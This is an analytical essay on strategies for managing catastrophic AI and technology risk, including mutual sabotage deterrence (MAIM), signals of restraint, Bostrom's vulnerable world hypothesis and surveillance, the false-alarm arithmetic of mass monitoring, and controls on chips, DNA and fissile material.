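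The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Companies already use AI to help human researchers, but that is not an intelligence recursion. Sabotage would begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. Each step would show growing alarm and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss their limits, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a breakout.

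Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat terrorists and other rogue actors differently from rival powers. A rival power has cities, industry and an AI programme of its own to lose, so it can see a benefit in mutual limits. A terrorist group has no big data centre for anyone to sabotage and may not care about punishment. The strategy is therefore to deny such groups the chips and AI models they would need, just as states try to keep uranium from them. This division works less well for a small state with a deadly virus. Its government has plenty to lose, but it may have no AI programme with which to take part in mutual sabotage, and it already has the weapon.

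### Would the sabotage work?

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy broke the prediction that sabotage would slow AI development into three claims. He thought it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought it 60 per cent likely to carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The same estimates imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. The estimates are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that China's willingness to attack depends partly on how it expects the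 United States to respond.

Delaney considers attacks including hiring American criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, firing missiles at data centres and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy its electronics. He thinks the more violent ones are much less likely. Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also say Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

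A common objection is that nobody can tell when to start. Computing power and automation increase gradually, and IAPS points out that a leader could advance in steps too small to provoke an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states may also see little of one another's progress. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that any such scheme assumes AI development has some stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. MIRI notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres, depended on the same assumption.

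Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has wanted to test how destructive it would have to be. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because a state knows whether it has attacked a power grid, but a company might automate its research gradually, with no single decision that a rival would recognise as the start. Inspections would help, but the states most likely to attempt a breakout have the least reason to admit inspectors.

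Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a critique that Delaney helped write, questions whether one country could get far enough ahead to frighten others into attacking, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the lead might still not become huge, because a state that is falling behind can steal the leader's models. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, well short of what it takes to stop the best-resourced states. Theft would let the state that is behind catch up without violence if it had the chips to run the stolen models. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so theft might not be enough.

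### Mazarr's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 RAND essay, Mazarr argues that the threats behind MAIM are not credible. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also fears that two governments watching each other for an ambiguous moment of danger would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If one side reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it might be able to block the attack.

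He also thinks MAIM is the opposite of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither had much to gain from striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would always be ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered several of these points in a 2025 reply to an earlier article by Mazarr and two colleagues. They said that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because the sabotage itself removes the threat, and that it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. In their view, the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without a doctrine of sabotage. The data centres needed for the best AI are large, hot and hard to put underground, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A state that insisted on racing would have to divert effort into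 protecting its programme, which would reveal its intentions.

Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets is strong against a plan to destroy a country's AI industry, but less so against a plan to delay one training run. A delay may be all the saboteur needs at first, but unless it leads to an agreement, the saboteur will have to act again, against a rival that has learned from the first attack and dispersed its equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would consider sabotage even if no one had given it a name. But a government that adopted sabotage as a doctrine would also have to plan attacks and plant software in its rival's networks, and a rival that discovered this could easily mistake it for preparation for war.

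Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely and avoid falling far behind. They would disperse and harden their AI infrastructure, strengthen hospitals, power grids and other services against disruption, and work together against terrorist use of AI. This plan, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", depends on his forecast that superintelligence will come gradually and unevenly, with breakthroughs in some fields years before others. He accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change both governments' calculations. In that case, dispersed and hardened data centres would make a dangerous project harder to stop, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want to leave data centres exposed.

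### Can the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States, as the leader, could make a preventive attack less tempting by showing restraint. By this they mean deciding not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it gets AI that would allow it to. They call such an attack on a country's survival "trampling". For restraint to protect the United States from a desperate attack, a frightened adversary would have to believe the promise.

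In the model in their appendix, the leader may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The rival can start a war now, in which each side loses c, or it can wait. If it waits and the leader then uses its advantage, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive leader would gain V_D from domination. The leader can make a promise that carries a penalty of m if it breaks it. An aggressive leader keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V_D, so a rival that expects aggression will be reassured only by a penalty that large.

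The rival may need less reassurance than this if it isn't sure that domination is possible. Suppose that it would lose 40 from war now and 100 from being dominated. If the leader were certain to become dominant, the rival would attack once it thought the leader more than 40 per cent likely to be aggressive. But if it sees an even chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, and an even chance that this leader would then get it, its risk of being dominated is at most 25 per cent. It therefore prefers to wait, even if it is sure that the leader is aggressive. Patell and Guest think that real governments will have such doubts and that modest reassurance could therefore be enough. Those doubts will shrink as the leader's AI improves, so reassurance that works today may fail when the leader is close to gaining the advantage.

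Costly signals are actions that make a promise more believable because they are expensive, or because breaking the promise would be. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

| Kind of cost | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow that would damage the government's reputation if it broke it | A dominant state may care little about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now, whatever happens later | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
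| Instalment cost | A continuing expense, such as running a base | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Assets that the leader gets back only if it keeps its word | The gains from domination may be larger |

Sunk costs don't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would accept any cost that a restrained one would. The aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding an early war, since peace gives it time to reach a position from which it can dominate everyone. As a reducible cost, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The arrangement could last indefinitely, but an aggressive United States might be able to capture the chips at the moment it attacked.

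All these signals face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country whose economy has grown many times over through AI. The signals also face a type shift problem, because the people in power change, and so do the aims of those who stay. A rival may therefore be unable to predict what a later government will do, even from an honest promise. George W. Bush and Tony Blair made the agreement with Gaddafi, but both had left office by 2011, when different leaders decided to bomb his army. Delaney doubts that anything a state says or does before becoming dominant could bind it afterwards, since the usual international pressures would no longer apply.

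Patell and Guest's more ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make trampling difficult or impossible. A leader might build AI that can't design decisive weapons, or AI that can but refuses to. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to verify that the systems it knew about were safe and that the leader had no others, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Even a harmless-looking system could contribute to research that others turned into weapons, or help to build a successor without the safeguards. The guarantee would have to survive every new generation of AI, and a mechanism strong enough to make it last could also lock in bad rules.

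### Restraint for some, disarmament for others

A leader that wants to reassure its rivals may want to keep the option of disarming a small state that has a virus. The definition of restraint allows this, because bombing a laboratory doesn't have to threaten a country's survival. But most of the measures that would make a promise of restraint credible would prevent limited attacks as well as trampling. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Such weapons would be useless against a state that was quietly preparing a virus and had attacked nobody. AI systems that refuse to violate another country's sovereignty would also be unable to disarm that state, and a formal policy of never striking first would forbid it.

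The leader could ask for exceptions, but a rival would then have to trust the leader to use them only against real threateners. Patell and Guest suggest stronger congressional control over the decision to strike. They note that the Trump administration claimed it didn't need Congress's approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran, which it justified partly as the defence of another nation. They think a future government could use the same reasoning to justify using AI to overpower a rival. A public debate in Congress would reassure other countries, but it would give a threatener time to move its weapons or use them.

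Intelligence gathering causes a similar problem, because Russia or China could hardly tell whether a worldwide search for a threatener's hidden weapons also covered their own. Mazarr's strategy has the same weakness, because it combines a promise not to attack with the best possible intelligence on potential targets.

Geofencing might be a partial solution. Patell and Guest describe missiles that would disable themselves on entering an adversary's airspace, which is simpler to check than whether an attack counts as aggression. A leader could use geofencing to protect the major powers while keeping its weapons usable elsewhere. That might lower the risk of a great-power war, if the leader had no unrestricted weapons in reserve. But every country outside the protected area would learn that it might be a target, and would have more reason to hide its weapons, automate them or build worse ones.

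## What would it take to watch everyone?

Missiles restricted by national borders are no help against a weapon that a few people could make in any country, including the dominant power's own. To stop such people in advance, a government would have to notice their preparations without already knowing whom to watch. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers how far such surveillance might have to go.

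Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks people have avoided one through luck rather than careful policy, and that they can't un-invent a technology once they have it.

Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to keep quiet, but persuading them would have meant explaining why, which would have spread the secret. The US government might have closed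 every physics department. Some of the dismissed physicists would then have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves.

Governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but some would always have remained. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Extortionists could have made nuclear threats without controlling a state. The surviving authorities would have enforced their bans with paid informants, police raids and constant monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, because in the other one society collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

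### The hypothesis

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
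2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than twice the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction to identify disasters bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

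He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

### Which dangers surveillance could stop

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and watching individuals is the main remedy for only one of them.

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people want mass destruction and can easily cause it | Preventive policing |
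| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | Agreement or force between states |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Regulation, and agreement between states to impose it |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody foresees the harm | Caution before the experiment |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Punishment wouldn't prevent this if, as he finds plausible, more than one person in a million can't be deterred, which is over 8,200 people in a population of 8.2 billion.

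In a Type 2a case, the state itself does the harm, so its control over its citizens doesn't help. Better control might make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting. Bostrom's example is a world in which navies can easily track missile submarines and whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed. Two rivals could end up in this position if both had the sensors that might let a dominant AI power disarm others. The remedy would be an authority able to make all states dismantle their weapons and accept inspection.

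Surveillance is also less important for most Type 2b dangers. Pollution, for example, accumulates slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The main difficulty is getting enough states to adopt the rules.

A small state with a virus falls between these categories. Individuals may be able to make the virus too, but if the government is making it, the local police will protect the laboratory. Bostrom discusses a related case where one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, and one country refuses to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. He thinks other states would have grounds to complain, as they do against a failed state that shelters pirates, and that an effective world authority could force the country to comply. For the purposes of the hypothesis, a superpower could also do this if it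 were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone in an emergency.

To watch everyone, a dominant AI power would first have to persuade, pay or defeat every government that refused to allow monitoring. A state with hidden weapons would resist monitors much as it would resist a disarming strike.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he made Orwellian on purpose. The system works as follows:

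1. Cameras and microphones on the tag record in every direction and continuously upload the encrypted recording.
2. AI software interprets it in real time, using the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
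5. If the wearer keeps doing something forbidden after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. AI systems and people watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that at a hypothetical cost of about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's 8.2 billion people, that would total about $1.15 trillion a year, still roughly 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and save much of the cost of police, courts and prisons.

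Continuous video of everyone, even at a modest one megabit per second, would probably amount to several times what the internet now carries. Each person would generate about 11 gigabytes a day, or 4 terabytes a year. A tag could avoid sending most of this by analyzing the video itself and uploading only the suspicious parts, but investigators could not then look back at what a suspect had done earlier. Covering everyone may be harder than making the cameras cheap. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home, and a plotter would have good reason to move to a place where the tags often failed.

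### Why build it before the danger appears?

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the system after a specific danger became visible. It would take many years to build it, make it reliable and win political support for it. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. In the worst case, governments would have hours or days to respond.

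He still expects agreement between states to be slow, as he did in *Existential Risks*. During the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but after decades of effort the superpowers had achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom suggests that states could develop the ability to surveil and intercept people early without using it fully. He admits that even an idle system could make oppression more likely, because a later government might switch it on. Technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use (he calls this structured transparency), might reduce that risk. He also argues that starting a careful project in calm times might keep states from rushing into a more dangerous one during a panic.

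However, an idle system may not meet the deadline. If governments had only hours, they couldn't hand out 8.2 billion tags, so people would have to be wearing them already. Nobody would know how often the software raised false alarms unless it had already been running on real people. It would also have to recognise preparations for a kind of attack that nobody had thought of when it was trained. An advanced AI system might learn to do this from a written description of the new method, but only if the authorities heard of the method before the first attacker used it.

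Bostrom calls his argument a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, but he does not judge whether they would be desirable overall, so citing him as recommending the Panopticon overstates his position. He mentions that surveillance could encourage conformity and protect despots, and that an extremist group could capture a world government, but he deliberately leaves others to weigh these dangers.

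### How many alarms would be false?

Even a very accurate system would raise far more false alarms than real ones, because so few people are plotting mass murder. Suppose the system checks each of 8.2 billion people once a day and wrongly flags one check in a million. It would raise about 8,200 false alarms a day, or 3 million a year. If 82 real plots occurred that year and the system detected each one once, only about 1 alarm in 36,500 would be real.

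An error rate of one in a million is optimistic. At one in 10,000, there would be about 300 million false alarms a year. Someone who lived to 80 would go through about 29,000 checks and, even at one in a million, have a 3 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The alarms wouldn't fall evenly, since a microbiologist or a farmer with a shed full of fertiliser might set them off every month.

If each alarm took ten minutes to review, only about 170 people working eight-hour shifts could handle 8,200 a day. The harm comes from what officers do next, because a visit from armed police is much worse for an innocent person than having someone glance at a recording. Each reviewer would also see a real plot only about once every three years, and might by then be bored and no longer expecting one.

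Further checks would help a lot if their errors were independent. In the following example, each additional check dismisses 99 per cent of the remaining false alarms and keeps 99 per cent of the real ones.

| Stage | False alarms a year | Real plots still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First check | 2,993,000 | 82 | 1 in 36,500 |
| After a second check | 29,930 | 81 | 1 in 370 |
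| After a third check | 299 | 80 | about 1 in 5 |

AI systems could do the extra checks quickly, perhaps by comparing a recording with the person's job, purchases and earlier behaviour. But two systems trained on similar data will tend to make the same mistakes. If 1 per cent of the original false alarms came from innocent work that no such system could tell apart from weapon-making, about 30,000 false alarms would remain however many times they were checked. Sending someone who understands the work might settle most of these cases. The extra checks also dismiss about two real plots a year.

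In a footnote, Bostrom suggests showing each suspicious recording, without names, to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten think it needs investigation. With 8,200 alarms a day, each person would be called on about once every 27 years. If each citizen wrongly suspects an innocent person 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 3 per cent of false alarms would reach the authorities, or 84,000 a year. At 10 per cent, more than half would. The citizens' mistakes would often coincide, though, because most of them couldn't tell a culture for a vaccine from one for a weapon.

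Repeated checks also give the system more chances to catch a slow plot. If it had a 5 per cent chance of noticing a plot on any one day, it would catch 99.4 per cent of plots that took 100 days, but only 5 per cent of those that took an afternoon. This calculation again assumes that the system's mistakes are independent from one day to the next, but a plotter who has learned to look innocent will look innocent every day.

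How many misses the world can survive depends on the weapon. If the system stops 99 per cent of the 82 annual plots and each successful one destroys a city of 5 million people, the world loses about 41 cities in fifty years, far fewer than the 246 it would take to kill 15 per cent of humanity. If each successful plot instead starts a pandemic that ends civilization, the same system has a 56 per cent chance of missing at least one in the first year. To lower that chance to 1 per cent, it would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of plots. To get closer to that figure, its operators would have to lower the software's threshold for raising an alarm, which would produce more false alarms.

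Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 82 plots and one plotter in each, that would mean 8,200 innocent prisoners a year. To stay within that number, the later checks could let through at most 1 in 365 of the original false alarms. He also suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. If 10 million people were on the list, false alarms would fall to about 3,650 a year, but if half the plotters weren't on it, the system would miss 41 of the 82 plots.

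### What has bulk surveillance achieved against terrorism?

No government has built anything like the Panopticon. The nearest evidence comes from bulk surveillance, in which intelligence agencies collect data about large numbers of people, most of whom they don't suspect of anything. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records listed who called whom and when, but not what they said.

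*Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) presents a six-month study by the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency. The board's five members received classified briefings, saw secret court opinions, and let the intelligence agencies check draft passages on the programme's effectiveness for factual errors. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. They found one case in seven years in which it had helped to identify a terrorist, and concluded that the authorities would have found him without it (Perez 2014, CNN). The board recommended by three votes to two that the government end the programme.

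A later British review reached a more favourable conclusion about other programmes. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) assessed four powers that British agencies had or wanted: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records about communications in bulk, hacking equipment in bulk, and using large sets of personal data. David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, and his team studied some 60 detailed cases and internal documents. They also questioned about 85 intelligence officials, partly about whether other methods would have worked as well. The team found a proven operational case for every power except bulk hacking, for which the case was distinct but not yet proven. Alternatives, where they existed, were often slower, more dangerous or less effective.

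The agencies supplied the 60 cases, so they could have chosen their successes. Anderson's team tried to correct for this by reading internal papers and asking about alternatives, but cases in which a search wasted time or led to an innocent person would still have been harder to find. When he introduced the report on the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's page *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson stressed that nobody had asked him whether the powers were desirable or what safeguards they needed.

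The two reviews don't necessarily conflict. The American board judged one database of domestic call records, mainly by its effect on terrorism, while Anderson considered broader powers that the agencies also used against spies, hackers and child abusers. In July 2014 the American board reached a different conclusion about another NSA programme, which collected the messages of selected foreigners abroad and had provided the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot in about thirty cases. Collecting data about everyone thus achieved less than collecting the messages of people the NSA already had a reason to choose.

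Seven years without a decisive success is weak evidence if there were few plots to find. A programme that made the difference in one plot out of ten would have about a one-in-three chance of no successes after ten plots. The methods were also quite unlike the Panopticon's. NSA analysts began with telephone numbers that they already linked to terrorism, fewer than 300 in 2012, and looked for contacts. A lone plotter who has told nobody leaves no such contacts to trace, but a camera around his neck might reveal him. The reviews are therefore weak evidence about whether total surveillance would catch him, but they are a reason to distrust any claim that a database will find plotters simply because it includes everyone.

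Bostrom adds that even the attacks of September 11 were very small compared with the destruction his hypothesis describes. A tool that isn't worth using against ordinary terrorism might be worth using against a weapon that could kill a billion people, but only if it has some chance of working.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The hypothesis doesn't include a date. If the first black ball is a thousand years away, the present generation has little reason to build a Panopticon. Bostrom says the strength of his reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. For surveillance alone, the relevant probability is lower, because the danger must also be one that watching individuals could stop, and it must arrive while the system is running. Suppose the hypothesis is 20 per cent likely to be true, half of that probability concerns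 Type 1 dangers, and a quarter of those would arrive in the next fifty years. The relevant probability is then 2.5 per cent. With billions of lives at stake that is still a lot, but the lower probability makes the harms of surveillance harder to justify.

Some critics argue that other inventions, such as cheap vaccines and good masks, might do more against an engineered virus than cameras would, and that faster progress might bring them sooner. A defender of Bostrom can answer that inventing a vaccine is much easier than getting it to billions of people, while an attacker needs to release a virus only once. A Type 1 vulnerability is also, by definition, one in which civilization's ordinary defences fail, but this leaves open whether any real technology will ever meet the definition. Anyone who thinks defences will usually keep up has reason to consider Bostrom's hypothesis less likely.

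The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as too random. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Researchers could use it to identify the dangerous technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", in advance and avoid developing them. Ćirković compares this to the work of a mechanic, who can see which parts of a broken car are likely to fail without knowing every part in detail. Forecasters already use simpler maps in particular industries, but nothing close to the one he wants exists.

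Mapping which technologies could destroy a civilization would be hard because nobody has seen it happen. Publishing the map would also be dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom warns that research on risks can itself spread harmful information, and a list of the easiest ways to kill a billion people would be an extreme example. Still, a rough secret map might give governments years of warning instead of days, which would weaken the case for building the Panopticon before anyone knows what to watch for.

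Ćirković also worries that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He fears that more policing would bring a society closer to totalitarianism and radicalise more people, which would seem to justify even more policing. He names this problem after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković recommends working against totalitarian movements and helping radicalised people to change their minds.

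A novel is poor evidence for how often this happens, and Ćirković offers no estimate, but we can calculate how large the effect would have to be. If surveillance stops half of all plots, it does more harm than good once it more than doubles the number of people who plot. If it stops 90 per cent, the number would have to grow more than tenfold, and if it stops 99 per cent, more than a hundredfold. Radicalisation is therefore a serious objection to a mediocre system but a weak one to an almost perfect system, unless the system radicalises people for years before it becomes reliable.

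Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would achieve much. He thinks a future weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and that these possibilities are roughly equally likely. If one attacker is enough to end civilization, and there are thousands of potential attackers, halving their number makes little difference. He guesses that it would reduce the total Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The same reasoning suggests that doubling their number would add little risk, which weakens Ćirković's warning about radicalisation.

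Ćirković doesn't reject the hypothesis, and he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as tracking important biotechnology materials and equipment. He warns that these would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

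## Can monitoring be limited to a few critical inputs?

If a weapon requires something very few people buy, such as a uranium centrifuge or a thousand AI chips, a government can watch who has it and leave nearly everyone else alone. This works only if the input comes from few suppliers, outsiders can see where it goes, and a weapon-maker can't use something else instead. Uranium and plutonium meet these conditions well, AI chips meet them for now, and synthetic DNA meets them badly.

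### Fissile material, DNA and chips

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The plants that make these materials are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a bomb is a smaller job that a state can do quickly on a military base and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives.

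Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, inspectors measure it, and cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved it between visits. The system covers more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI draft treaty that borrows from IAEA safeguards. The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if a bomb's worth of plutonium (8 kg) or highly enriched uranium goes missing.

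At a large plant, even a small measurement error can equal several bombs' worth of plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes a year, so an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Safeguards also don't cover most of the material already in weapons programmes, because the nuclear powers keep it outside the system. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed plants.

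Synthetic DNA is much harder to control. Companies make it to order, and some screen each order by comparing it with the genes of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and in early 2026 two American senators introduced a bill to require it.

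The screening has been unreliable. In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped researchers disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. But a government could make a virus with its own DNA-making machines, or grow a natural sample without ordering any DNA. Screening is cheap and worth having against amateurs, but it would barely slow a state like the one in Matolcsi's example.

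A few companies supply almost all advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC of Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest details, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. However, China is building its own supply chain.

| Input | Scarcity | Visibility | Substitutes |
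|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Few states can produce it | Large plants, though some are underground | None for a nuclear bomb |
| Synthetic DNA | Many companies sell it cheaply | Only the seller sees an order | Natural samples, or a machine of one's own |
| AI chips | A handful of companies make the best ones | Big data centres are obvious, small ones aren't | Older chips, rented chips, better algorithms |

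### Finding the chips and checking their use

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that states keep AI chips from terrorists by monitoring shipments, maintaining inventories, verifying that owners scrap obsolete chips, and warning allies about suspicious shipments. It also suggests building geolocation into the chips, which it describes as a fairly well-defined technical problem, unlike enforcing export controls.

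One way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 km round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the computer. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

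American senators introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require location checks on exported chips, and in December Nvidia, the leading chip designer, said it had built optional software for such checks. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Governments also want the sales. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering exports to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, case by case.

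Scher and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of stopping anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Their proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many to train. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission.

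Members would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Members would update a register of their clusters every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

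Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the operator had described it honestly. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues thought remote monitoring that could resist a capable state was still two to five years away, so inspectors would have to be on site at first.

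They focus on training because it is far easier to detect that someone is training a new model than to tell whether someone is using an existing one for dangerous research. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously speed up such research much. AI systems have since become considerably better at research, so inspectors might now have to monitor how people use finished models too, which would be more intrusive.

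### What happens to a state that refuses

The draft begins with incentives. Members could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, though the coalition could stop that too. A state that kept trying to build superintelligence would face sanctions and then possibly action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and allows for "pre-emptive actions". Under the definitions used earlier, many of these would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a half-built data centre is not an imminent attack.

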